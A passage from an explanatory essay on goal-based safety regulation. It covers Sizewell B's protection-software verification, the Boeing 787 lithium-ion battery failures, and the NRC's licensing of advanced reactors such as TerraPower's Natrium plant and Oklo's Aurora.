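The inspectorate had considered asking more of the software. In 1991 it judged that software meeting all the inspectorate's requirements could be credited with 10⁻⁴, and that demonstrating 10⁻⁵ was not practicable. Ulbrich also gives 10⁻⁴ as the target for the four channels together. In the end, the safety case's assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the software was good enough for 10⁻³, which was all that the rest of the safety case needed.

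The backup's lack of software matters because two teams who write separate programs for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. The study group, drawing on an experiment by Leveson and John Knight, suggests that a second program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Darlington has two computer systems, and Welbourne understood that its owners claimed 10⁻⁴ for each and treated them as independent, which would give 10⁻⁸. The study group's rule of thumb would give about 10⁻⁵.

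### What the inspectorate demanded

The inspectorate used what it called its special case procedure, meant for equipment whose technology rules out the usual ways of showing that it is sound. According to a minister's summary in Hansard in October 1991, the inspectorate's published requirements were excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from the prototype onwards.

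To show excellence of production, Nuclear Electric had to prove that Westinghouse, which supplied the software, had followed accepted standards such as IEC 880. It also had to prove that every feature of the program could be traced to a requirement. Westinghouse's programmers worked under rules that banned error-prone coding practices. The program also checks itself as it runs, for example by rejecting readings outside the possible range.

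The independent assessment was unusually large. Ulbrich puts it at about 250 person-years, roughly as much work as Westinghouse had already done. The program had about 100,000 lines, or about 400 for each person-year of checking. In the defence industry, by contrast, Littlewood and colleagues found that independent assessment might take a few percent of the development budget.

The checking of the software was only partly independent. Outside firms did much of the work, but Nuclear Electric did some of it and needed the approval to open its station. Nuclear Electric had not written the software, so it could look for Westinghouse's mistakes with a fresh eye, but only the inspectorate had neither built the system nor stood to gain from it.

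### Checking 100,000 lines

One of the firms analysed the code without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the work, and Ulbrich summarises it. The analysis was retrospective because the software already existed. The analysts used MALPAS, a set of tools from a Ministry of Defence research establishment. They translated the program into the tools' language one procedure (a small block of code) at a time. The tools then worked out a formula for how each output depended on the inputs, and the analysts compared these formulas with the specification.

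Suppose the specification requires a shutdown whenever the pressure falls below some limit. A tester can try a few hundred pressures, but the formula covers every possible pressure, including those nobody would think to test.

The analysts sent Nuclear Electric about 2,000 comments:

| Result | Share of comments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible malfunction of the protection system | none | 0 |
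| Change to the requirements or specification | 40% | 800 |
| Non-critical change to the code | 8% | 160 |
| No change needed | 52% | 1,040 |

This is good evidence that the code met its specification. But five times as many comments led to changes in the documents as in the code, and this is a problem because the analysts were judging the code against those documents. A specification can omit a hazard, just as a safety case can, and Littlewood and colleagues thought that mistakes in requirements generally have the most serious effects.

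Nuclear Electric also checked the compiler, the program that turns programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Its engineers translated both the code and the compiled instructions into the MALPAS language and compared them. They found 11 mismatches, one of which was a serious defect in the compiler. Ulbrich notes that these results leaked and were never officially published. If they are right, checking only the programmers' code would have missed a real fault.

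Rolls-Royce and Associates then ran about 55,000 randomly generated tests on the system. Each took about five minutes, so all of them would have taken about 190 days of continuous running. By count alone, this exceeds the roughly 46,000 failure-free trials needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁴.

That figure assumes tests that match the mix of real emergencies. Some specialists wanted more tests chosen this way, so that they could measure the probability of failure directly. At five minutes each, the 4,600 tests needed for 10⁻³ would have taken 16 days, although preparing them and checking every result would have taken much longer. Littlewood and colleagues report that this dispute was never settled, because there was no agreed principle for deciding how much confidence was enough. The lack of rules therefore affected the reviewers as well as the developer.

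### The critics and their answers

*Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (The Independent, July 1992) reported that the government's own nuclear safety advisers were worried. They expected software this complex to contain undetected faults, and they noted that the backup did not cover every kind of emergency. The inspectorate had asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. A company spokesman denied that the backup was inadequate in any way.

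The British Computer Society followed with an open letter. Wilkie (1993) reported in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* that the society's experts thought it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. They also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program matched its specification, and they too wanted a better secondary system. Around the same time, the government received letters from six MPs and about 300 printed postcards on the subject, according to Hansard (1993).

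Roy White, who managed control and instrumentation at Sizewell for Nuclear Electric, answered that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. Even if the argument for the software was badly wrong and the computers failed in 1 emergency out of 10, the hard-wired system would still prevent all but 1 in 10,000 of those failures from causing an accident. For a fault that occurs once a year, the yearly chance of an accident would then be about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times worse than planned but not hopeless.

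A fault that the backup does not cover might occur once in 10,000 years. The yearly chance of an accident from it would also be about 1 in 100,000, but this depends on the fault being so rare, and its rarity is an estimate. There may also be many such faults. White's answer is therefore strong for common faults but weaker for rare ones. The critics had good reason to concentrate on the backup.

The inspectorate told the society that its letter raised no new safety issues (Hansard, 1993). In October 1993, two months before the planned date for loading fuel, the inspectorate had still not finished assessing the computer system (Hansard, 1993). It eventually gave its consent.

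Nuclear Electric's argument could succeed partly because it claimed little for the software, which had a hard-wired system as backup. Without that system, the software would have needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ for frequent faults, and demonstrating this at five minutes per test would have taken about 440 years. A new technology may have no older one to back it up. The company also had money for 250 person-years of checking, and its inspectors could keep fuel out of the reactor and knew enough about software to specify what they wanted. The European official who told Leveson that his staff simply accepted applicants' calculations could not have run this procedure.

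### From a special case to standing guidance

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the inspectorate's successor, has made the procedure permanent in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), its guidance for inspectors (NS-TAST-GD-046). The guidance combines the three demands of 1991 into two "legs". The first, production excellence, covers the developer's methods and testing. For the second, independent confidence-building, a separate team checks the finished software, preferably with different techniques, and examines the developer's tests.

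If these checks turn up many faults, the operator has to correct them, review the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This gives the developer a good reason to find its own mistakes first.

The guidance limits the claim for any single computer-based safety system to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and cites the study group's report among its sources for the figure. A developer who offers no strong justification can claim only 3 × 10⁻¹, which assumes that the system will fail in nearly a third of emergencies. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, the other should not. The regulator now also highly recommends the kind of statistical testing that divided the specialists at Sizewell B, though it lets developers argue for other methods.

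These are rules of a sort, but they mostly govern the safety argument and leave the design of the software to the developer. The cap on reliability, like closing the pavement under the window crawler, works even if nobody knows how the software might fail. It is also provisional, since the regulator says better techniques could one day justify a lower probability of failure.

### Later reactors

EDF Energy's *I&C Tools, Development Process and Substantiation* describes EDF's design for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, which has two computer platforms and a non-computerised safety system on a third. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wanted the designers to justify their revised reliability figures for these systems, separately and in combination, and to settle the scope of the independent checks. In 2020 the engineering firm Atkins won the job of analysing the protection software with MALPAS.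 Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020) called this the tool's biggest formal proof yet. Atkins must finish the analysis before fuel can be loaded, according to Power Technology. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2024) reported that inspectors who visited in 2024 found the arrangements for testing the system appropriate.

The UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, had more trouble. Its developers found significant shortfalls in production excellence in their own computer platform and drew up a programme to fix them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) listed 24 findings for a future operator to resolve but still recommended accepting the design. This was less lenient than it may look, because the decision concerned a design on paper and the platform had a hardware-based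 secondary system behind it. An operator would still have had to supply the missing evidence later, when the regulator might find it harder to refuse approval.

Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor relies more on hard wiring than Sizewell B does. The hard-wired system at Sizewell B is the secondary one, whereas Rolls-Royce puts its hard-wired system in the highest safety class and the main reactor protection system in the class below, with a target of 10⁻³. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024), the inspector praised this choice, partly because it makes a cyber attack much less dangerous. So British regulators trust software with about as much as they did at Sizewell B three decades ago.

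### Thirty years of operation

Sizewell B is still running. In its latest periodic review, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2025) found no immediate safety concern that would require a shutdown, although it recommended that the operator redo parts of its own safety review.

We can learn little from this record about whether the software is as reliable as its makers claimed. A protection system may go for months without having to act, and Littlewood and colleagues warn that years of service are weak evidence for such a system. Suppose the computers have had to shut the reactor down twice a year since 1995, about 60 times in all, and have never failed. A system that failed once in every 100 emergencies, ten times worse than the safety case required, would still have a better than even chance of such a record. To show the required 10⁻³ with 99% confidence from real emergencies alone, Sizewell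 B would have to run for about 2,300 years at this rate.

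## The Boeing 787 battery: an argument that failed in service

Boeing made much stronger claims for the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner than the modest ones Nuclear Electric made for its software, and it put nothing around the batteries that could contain a fire. In January 2013 two of the batteries failed within nine days, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

The 787 carries two identical batteries. One powers electronic equipment on the ground and in flight, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. Each battery weighs 28 kilograms and has eight lithium-ion cells. If a cell gets hot enough, reactions inside it give off more heat, which speeds up the reactions in a process called thermal runaway. Pressure builds until a disc in the cell's case bursts, and the cell vents smoke and flammable liquid electrolyte.

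### Why the old battery rules did not fit

In September 2004, Boeing told the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that it wanted to use these batteries. The rules for aircraft batteries were largely a 1965 rewording of an older code, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007). The agency had added to them in 1977 and 1978 after a series of fires and failures in the nickel-cadmium batteries of small aircraft, just as the rules for boilers had followed accidents.

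Airlines had almost no experience with lithium-ion batteries, but makers of mobile phones and electric cars had already reported problems. Overcharging a cell could start a fire, and discharging it too far could ruin it. The electrolyte could also feed a fire. The FAA had never applied its fire rule for flammable fluids to batteries, because the electrolyte in older kinds could not do this.

The FAA therefore issued nine special conditions, numbered 25-359-SC, which took effect in November 2007. Several set goals. Condition 2 required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", and left Boeing to decide how. Condition 6 required that heat from a short circuit not endanger the aircraft's structure or essential systems. Other conditions specified equipment that Boeing had to fit, including an automatic control on the charging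 rate and a device to disconnect an overheating or failed battery from its charger.

The FAA had used the same conditions a year earlier for the Airbus A380, whose lithium-ion batteries powered only the emergency lights. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) points out that the FAA applied identical conditions to the two aircraft although their batteries differed in layout and capacity.

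In comments on the draft conditions, the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked the FAA to make sure that battery gases could not enter the cabin and to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA issued the conditions unchanged, replying that they already ruled out hazardous amounts of gas anywhere on board and were meant to prevent fires.

### A goal inside a system of rules

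Detailed, prescriptive airworthiness rules governed most of the 787, but the demonstration of battery safety was goal-based. Boeing proposed a plan of tests and analyses, and the FAA had to approve the plan and then judge the results. Only the FAA could issue the certificate that allowed the aircraft into service. But it let approved engineers at Boeing make some of the findings on its behalf, so people whose company needed the approval did part of the review.

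Boeing wrote a safety assessment, which listed hazards, estimated how often each would occur and pointed to tests. It did not have to write a safety case, which would have set out the reasoning from the evidence to each special condition. The 787 is therefore good evidence about how developers and regulators handle a goal when the technology is new, but weaker evidence about safety cases, because a defender can say that a written argument would have exposed the weak step. A critic can answer that the same engineers would have written the argument and the same officials would have read it.

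### What Boeing claimed

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the argument in its accident report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Boeing's September 2009 assessment identified two hazards. A battery that vented and caught fire would be catastrophic, so its probability had to be below one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹). A battery that vented smoke without fire would be only "hazardous", so the limit was one in ten million per flight hour (10⁻⁷).

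Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and required several layers of protection against it. Boeing was right to take that danger seriously. When GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, deliberately overcharged one cell in a test, a jet of flame melted through the battery's case.

Boeing classed an internal short circuit, in which current leaks between the electrodes inside a cell, under the milder hazard. It assumed that the affected cell would vent some smoke, that the aircraft's ventilation would clear it, and that the other seven cells would be unharmed. The argument therefore held only if cells very rarely vented and a short circuit in one cell did not spread to the others.

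For the first, Boeing relied on GS Yuasa's record with about 14,000 large industrial cells of similar construction, none of which had failed. GS Yuasa used this record to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual calculation is the failure-free trials formula adapted to hours of use:

λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

where λ is the highest failure rate consistent with the record, C the confidence required and T the total hours without a failure. GS Yuasa chose a confidence of 60%, which gives λ = 0.92/T. At 95%, which the Japanese investigators regard as more usual, λ is 3.0/T. The choice made the cells look about three times as reliable as they would have looked at the ordinary standard.

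That was a small part of the error. A larger question was whether the industrial record applied to an aircraft at all. The two kinds of cell had similar shapes but different ingredients, and industrial cells do not undergo changes in air pressure several times a day. GS Yuasa believed the ingredients might alter what happened when a cell failed but not how often cells failed. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell were used.

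### The nail test

The belief that a short circuit would stay in one cell rested mainly on a test that GS Yuasa ran in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail into one fully charged cell of a complete battery to force a short circuit. The cell vented smoke. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent, and nothing caught fire.

Boeing showed the result to the FAA and proposed to leave internal short circuits out of the certification tests. The FAA approved a plan without such a test in January 2007, ten months before the special conditions took effect. Boeing had to keep the plan up to date after that, but nobody put the test back.

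The test used a preproduction battery with vents arranged differently from those of the aircraft's battery. The battery was at roughly the temperature of the equipment bay in flight, although its specification allowed 70°C. GS Yuasa also left the battery's metal case ungrounded, whereas Boeing grounds it on the aircraft. The Japanese investigators think the missing ground wire was decisive. On the aircraft, a hot cell can swell until it touches a metal bar in the case. The ground wire then lets a large current flow, and the resulting arcs heat the cells nearby.

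After the 2013 failures, the two investigating agencies repeated the nail test under different conditions:

| Test | Ground wire | Starting temperature | Did other cells vent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | no | about that of the equipment bay | no |
| Japan, after 2013 | no | 30°C | no |
| Japan, after 2013 | yes | 30°C | yes |
| Japan, after 2013 | yes | 70°C | yes |
| NTSB, 2014 | yes | 11–14°C | no |
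| NTSB, 2014 | no | 70°C | yes, all of them |

Heat and wiring both seem to matter. The failure spread at 70°C without a ground wire and did not spread at 11–14°C with one, so the ground wire alone cannot explain the results. Each condition was tested only once, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

The same is true of the original test. A battery in which the failure spread half the time would pass a single test half the time. To show with 99% confidence that the failure spread less than half the time, GS Yuasa would have needed seven passes in a row, all under conditions resembling those on the aircraft. The companies told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests on batteries, but no records of them were available to the investigators.

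### Two failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, cleaners on a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston noticed smoke in the rear cabin. The 183 passengers had already left. A mechanic found the auxiliary power unit's battery burning, with flames about three inches high, and firefighters needed more than an hour to remove the battery from the aircraft. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours.

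Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing over Shikoku in Japan when a battery warning came on and the pilots noticed a strange smell. They landed at Takamatsu, where everyone left by the emergency slides and four passengers suffered minor injuries. The main battery was wrecked but had not caught fire. The FAA grounded the American fleet the same day.

In both batteries, one cell had overheated and the failure had spread to others. The investigators ruled out overcharging, the only cause of fire that Boeing had recognised, and concluded that the failure began with an internal short circuit. Neither agency found the cause of the short circuit. The NTSB suspected manufacturing defects, after finding wrinkled electrodes and a risk of stray metal particles at GS Yuasa's factory. France's accident investigators objected that nobody had found particles in the burnt Boston battery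 or proved that the wrinkles did any harm.

The worldwide fleet had flown about 52,000 hours by then. Two failures in that time come to about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or 400 times the rate Boeing had claimed. Two failures are too few to establish the true rate, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000. GS Yuasa's low confidence level explains a factor of three. Most of the remaining gap must come from treating the industrial cells as a guide to cells in an aircraft. Boeing's 10⁻⁷ was the risk only if its argument was sound, and as the flawed-argument formula would suggest, the more important risk was a flaw in the argument itself.

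### What the reviewers missed

Boeing's assessment relied on the assumption that a short circuit would stay in one cell, but neither stated nor justified it. Boeing said it had followed a draft FAA guide, under which developers should identify and justify their assumptions, and use extra caution in the analysis or the design where they could not justify them fully. The NTSB could not reconcile the assessment with that guide. Boeing's authorised engineers and the FAA's own engineers had missed the problem in several reviews.

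The NTSB attributes part of this to poor FAA guidance, which did not explain to the agency's engineers how to trace each special condition to the hazards, assumptions and tests that were supposed to satisfy it. If somebody had listed these links, the entry for condition 2 would probably have shown that no test put a cell into thermal runaway. The assumption doesn't appear in the minutes of the monthly meetings between the FAA and Boeing either.

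Boeing and the FAA had also interpreted Condition 2 narrowly. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), witnesses from both organizations said at a hearing in April 2013 that they had applied it only to failures that ended in fire. They had also believed that only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature. The condition contains neither limit. Even a well-written goal depends on how the developer and the regulator interpret it, and here they agreed on an interpretation that the planned tests could satisfy.

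The FAA had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to decide which tests and analyses were necessary. It did not audit GS Yuasa before the Boston fire because it regarded the battery as a backup and so not critical. The NTSB blamed Boeing for a design that could not withstand the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this flaw.

In November 2006, the month of the nail test, a development battery caught fire while the charger's manufacturer was charging it. Investigators suspected that a cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other cell had then overcharged. In July 2009 a cell vented in another laboratory, again probably because of an internal short circuit. The FAA knew about both warnings, and the companies redesigned the battery's electronics after each one.

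The safety engineer Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, argues that these events contradicted the safety assessment and that nobody revised it afterwards. The 2006 fire supports his argument well, since a short circuit may have started it. The 2009 event is more ambiguous because the failure stayed in one cell, as Boeing had assumed it would. The NTSB warns against taking this as confirmation, because that test was not designed to find out whether a failure would spread.

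### A steel box and a pipe

The FAA approved a redesigned battery in April 2013, about three months after the grounding. Boeing added insulation between the cells, lowered the charging voltage and tightened the checks at the factory. It also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

The enclosure changed what Boeing had to prove. Previously, the aircraft was safe only if cells hardly ever failed and failures did not spread. Now it could be safe even if both assumptions were wrong, provided the enclosure and duct worked. The hard-wired system at Sizewell B has the same advantage. The design also roughly met the pilots' union's 2007 request to keep battery gases out of the cabin.

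In January 2014, a cell in the redesigned battery vented in a 787 parked at Narita airport near Tokyo. The other seven cells survived, the enclosure held the electrolyte, and the gas left through the duct. The fleet had flown nearly 200,000 hours since the grounding, so one failure gives a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A single event is weak evidence about the rate, but it gives no sign that the cells had become as reliable as Boeing first claimed, even though the new design protected passengers better.

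### Could anyone have known in 2007?

A young field may have produced a bad argument, as critics of goal-based regulation would expect. Alternatively, any method available in 2007 might have missed the hazard, in which case the form of regulation made no difference.

The best evidence for the second reading is DO-311, a standard that came a few months too late to bind Boeing. RTCA, a non-profit that writes technical standards for aviation, published it in March 2008, and it set stricter tests for lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had co-chaired the committee, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Puts 787 Battery Through Safety Tests It Once Avoided* (2013), but did not have to use the standard because the special conditions were already in place. An official quoted in Nextgov's *FAA Did Not Require Boeing to Use Strict Test Standards on 787* (2013) said the FAA saw no need to test for catastrophic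 conditions, since the agreement with Boeing assumed that they would not occur. That reasoning is circular, because the tests were the way to check the assumption.

However, DO-311 might not have revealed the problem. The Japan Transport Safety Board notes that its severe tests relied on overcharging and that it had no proper procedure for an internal short circuit. When the NTSB investigated in 2014, experts still had no agreed way to simulate one. The agency tried three methods on single cells, and the highest temperature at the same spot on the case varied by method from about 240°C to 375°C. If a committee had written a compulsory short-circuit test in 2007, it could easily have chosen too mild a version. At normal flight temperature, the battery might have passed even a nail test with the ground wire attached, as it did in the NTSB's test.

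But by 2000, researchers working on car batteries for the US Department of Energy had already shown in tests that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, that it could spread from cell to cell, and that some designs then vented smoke and fire. The NTSB thinks the FAA might have seen the need for a test if it had consulted these researchers. Running the nail test at the battery's highest permitted temperature also required no new method. GS Yuasa ran its later tests for external short circuits and overcharging at 70°C, and the NTSB's battery failed completely at that temperature, even without a ground wire.

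Engineers in another industry had seen the failure years earlier, but the people reviewing Boeing's argument did not ask them. The claim that any method would have missed the hazard is therefore too generous. The critics are closer to the truth, but the field was immature mainly within aviation. The NTSB accordingly recommended that the FAA set up a panel of independent experts for new technology, and do so early, because manufacturers fix a design years before the aircraft enters service and find it hard to change afterwards. Such a panel would help with the first window crawler only if someone had already worked with similar pads.

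A prescriptive rule would not necessarily have protected the 787. A rule about short-circuit tests would have depended on the same unsettled science, but one requiring a vented, fireproof enclosure would have worked, and the FAA could have written it without knowing why cells fail. Boeing might have objected to the extra weight, and until January 2013 it could have cited its 10⁻⁷ figure in support.

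### Special conditions since then

The FAA kept the system and changed how it judged the evidence. In August 2014 it told the NTSB that RTCA was revising DO-311 in light of the Boston fire, and that the revision would address the need for a test in which an internal short circuit puts one cell into thermal runaway. Until the revision was ready, the FAA would tell each applicant which tests and analyses it would accept. The NTSB welcomed this but worried that a battery standard might again leave out how the battery is installed in the aircraft.

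The FAA also began to re-examine batteries it had already approved. Versions of the Boeing 737 and 777 had lithium-ion batteries under the same special conditions as the 787, but the FAA had agreed separately with each applicant how to show that the battery met them. The same goals had therefore led to a separate safety argument for each battery, and finding a weakness in one did not automatically lead to a check of the others.

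Regulators still use special conditions for lithium batteries. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation published a set for non-rechargeable lithium batteries on Boeing 757-200s modified by H4 Aerospace, a British company. The conditions describe the batteries as "a novel or unusual design feature", about eighteen years after the FAA wrote its conditions for the A380's emergency lights.

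## New reactor designs that existing nuclear rules do not fit

Existing aviation rules covered the 787 apart from its battery, but existing nuclear rules do not fit the coolant, the fuel or the possible accidents of some new reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tailored most of its reactor rules to large plants cooled by ordinary water, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies now want to build reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid sodium. In March 2026 the NRC gave one of them, TerraPower, a permit for a sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026), this was the first approval in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by water, and construction began in April.

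### A meltdown rule for fuel that is already liquid

Under the NRC's rules, anyone who wants to build a power reactor must assume a major release of radioactive material from the core and calculate the dose to people nearby. According to a footnote, applicants have generally assumed an accident with "substantial meltdown of the core". This is a sensible worst case for a water-cooled reactor, whose solid fuel melts if it is left uncooled for long enough. But in some molten salt reactors, the fuel is part of the salt and is liquid whenever the plant is running. An applicant could still calculate a dose from a "meltdown", but the result would not reflect what could go wrong in such a reactor.

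The NRC's usual measures of risk also do not fit new reactor designs well. For water-cooled reactors, the agency uses the chance of core damage as a stand-in for harm to people. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the NRC's efforts to find a measure that would suit any technology.

A developer can request exemptions from unsuitable rules one at a time, but exemptions only remove requirements. Sodium burns in air, for example, and a developer exempted from every rule that doesn't suit a sodium-cooled reactor would still have no rule about sodium fires.

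The alternative is to argue from how this reactor would behave in the accidents it could have. Sodium's boiling point is so high that the coolant stays liquid at close to atmospheric pressure, so there is little pressure to drive radioactive material out of a damaged plant. Water-cooled reactors, by contrast, keep their coolant under high pressure. TerraPower relies on this difference when it argues that its containment can safely have higher leak rates than those of earlier sodium-cooled designs.

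The NRC accepts this kind of argument. Its *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) explains that new reactors vary too much in coolant, fuel and safety systems for the agency to prescribe the contents of every application, so it endorsed a method for determining them. The developer may still need an exemption, but can use the argument to justify it.

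### Comparing accidents with a target

US utilities developed the method with support from the Department of Energy, and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, published it as a guide called NEI 18-04 (NEI, 2019).

The designers first list what could go wrong, using experience with earlier reactors and systematic searches for ways each part could fail. They then build a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how failures combine. If a coolant pump loses power, for example, the control rods may drop into the core or stick, and the backup cooling may work or fail. Each combination is a separate event sequence. For each sequence, the designers estimate a yearly frequency and the radiation dose that someone at the site boundary would receive in the 30 days after the release began.

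Next, the designers compare each sequence with a target curve, which allows higher doses for rarer sequences. The doses are in rem, and a person typically receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

| Kind of event sequence | Frequency per year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected during the plant's life | more than 1 in 100 | 1 rem, or less if it happens more than once in ten years |
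| Not expected during the plant's life | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | rises from 1 to 25 rem |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million | rises from 25 to 750 rem |

On a graph with logarithmic scales, straight lines join these points. For rare sequences, the line works out as:

D = 25 × (10⁻⁴ / f)⁰·⁶⁴²

where D is the target dose in rem and f is the yearly frequency. A dose of 750 rem, which would probably be fatal, is 30 times as large as one of 25 rem, but a sequence that causes it has to be 200 times as rare. The curve is therefore stricter about one large release than about many small ones that add up to the same dose.

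The NRC emphasises that the curve is not a legal limit. Designers use it to find out which sequences and equipment matter most. Separate limits apply to the combined risk from all the sequences. For people living within a mile of the site boundary, for instance, the average risk of an early death from radiation must not exceed 5 in 10 million a year. Without these combined limits, a designer could divide one fairly likely accident into many unlikely sequences, each of which met its own target.

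### A leak in a fuel-handling machine

TerraPower's letter to the regulator, *Transmittal of Response to NRC Request for Confirmation of Information* (2025), gives the frequencies and doses for 83 event sequences at Kemmerer. Two involve a machine that moves used fuel outside the reactor vessel. In both, radioactive material escapes from the fuel inside the machine, but the machine's casing holds it in as designed in the first sequence and performs badly in the second.

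| | Casing works | Casing performs badly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency per year | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mean dose | 0.14 rem | 46 rem |
| Target dose at that frequency | about 27 rem | about 730 rem |

The two frequencies imply that the casing performs badly in about 1 in 170 such accidents. Both doses are well below their targets. TerraPower's pessimistic estimates for the second sequence are a dose of 70 rem and a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The target at that frequency is about 310 rem, so the pessimistic dose is also below its target.

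To find out which equipment matters, engineers remove one protection from the model and compare the results with the curve again. Without a working casing, accidents of this kind would happen about 8.85 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and each would cause a dose of at least 46 rem. The target at that frequency is 27 rem, so the casing must be "safety-related", the class with the strictest requirements. *NRC Review of Kemmerer Unit 1 Construction Permit Application*, by the NRC engineers Radel and Anzalone (2025), uses the same casing as its example of how the method classifies equipment.

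Less important equipment goes into a middle class, with some special requirements, or a bottom class with none. Radel and Anzalone point out that the middle class is broad, including some equipment that would traditionally have been classified as safety-related and some that matters as much to the overall risk as equipment in the top class. Finally, a panel considers whether the plant depends too heavily on any one protection.

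A second guide, NEI 21-07 (NEI, 2021), explains how developers who use this method can write up the results. The industry calls the written argument an "affirmative safety case" because it gives positive reasons why the plant is safe instead of working through the old rules. The main claim is that the plant can control the heat it generates, remove that heat and contain radioactive material. The event sequences, their margins below the curve and the classified equipment support this claim.

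The two guides come close to the shared template that Rushby wants for safety cases. But the template was still new when TerraPower used it, since the NRC endorsed NEI 21-07 only in March 2024, the month the company applied.

In Britain, developers of new reactors have fewer detailed rules to seek exemptions from. The Office for Nuclear Regulation judges all designs against the same general principles, which include numerical targets for accident frequencies and doses. A company can put its design through a Generic Design Assessment before anyone chooses a site. In its preliminary safety report for such an assessment of the BWRX-300 reactor, GE Vernova identifies and groups the events that could start an accident, much as an American applicant would. But in Britain designers must also reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, even if a design already meets every target. NEI 18-04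 has no such general duty, although its panel may call for more protection. The British approach needs inspectors who can judge what is practicable for a design that nobody has built.

### Oklo's refusal

In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian company, applied to build and operate the Aurora, a small reactor in Idaho that would generate about 1.5 megawatts of electricity. World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* describes a design in which sealed heat pipes carry heat out of the core. Oklo had tried an early version of NEI 18-04, the industry's method, but based its application on its own argument, which would identify the worst credible accident and judge the design by that. It also claimed that the Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

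If that claim is right, the plant can be much simpler than an ordinary one. But the claim depends on how Oklo chose the worst accident, which the NRC's reviewers could not find out. *Oklo Inc* (2022), the NRC's letter to the company, describes their attempts. They accepted an incomplete application under a special two-step review and expected the first step to take five months. They then held meetings, examined internal documents and sent written questions. In December 2020 Oklo asked them to pause. In July 2021 it submitted two general reports on its methods. The reviewers found concepts in them but no procedure that someone else could repeat, and listed eight gaps. Oklo submitted revised reports that October, but the reviewers thought they added nothing substantial.

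The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after receiving it. It made no finding on whether the Aurora was safe, and left Oklo free to apply again.

The NRC refused this argument because it couldn't test it, which is evidence against the fear that officials will accept arguments they can't test. However, a missing explanation is easier to spot than a mistake in a detailed one. Boeing had given the FAA a test result and a failure rate, and several reviews missed what was wrong with them.

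### Permits for Kairos and TerraPower

Kairos Power began with a test reactor, Hermes, which the NRC gave it a permit to build in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in December 2023. Hermes will use molten salt to cool solid fuel and will generate no electricity. A test reactor limits the harm from a mistake and can provide evidence for a larger plant. But Hermes was still under construction when a writer for Nuclear News visited in mid-2026, so it had not yet provided any operating experience.

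TerraPower went straight to a 345-megawatt commercial plant. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in November 2025. The commissioners authorised the construction permit on 4 March 2026, according to an NRC (2026) news release, and the staff issued it five days later. TerraPower needs a separate licence to operate the plant.

TerraPower confirmed to the NRC that it had made two mistakes in applying NEI 18-04. When it chose the safety-related equipment, it used pessimistic estimates where the method calls for averages, which may have put too much equipment in the top class. It also skipped a step that identifies important equipment for the middle class. An additional check of its own had caught most of that equipment, and the company added the missing step to its procedure. Radel and Anzalone also report that some preventive controls, such as interlocks on fuel movements, had not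 gone through the classification at all because of how TerraPower had modelled them.

Reviewers can find these kinds of errors when they know what the developer was supposed to do. Oklo's reviewers had no agreed procedure to compare its work with. But an agreed procedure does little to help reviewers find a mistake in the procedure itself, or an accident that nobody has included in the model.

### What TerraPower still has to show

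The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts legally required to review reactor applications, supported the permit. Its November 2025 *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* also lists a good deal of unfinished work.

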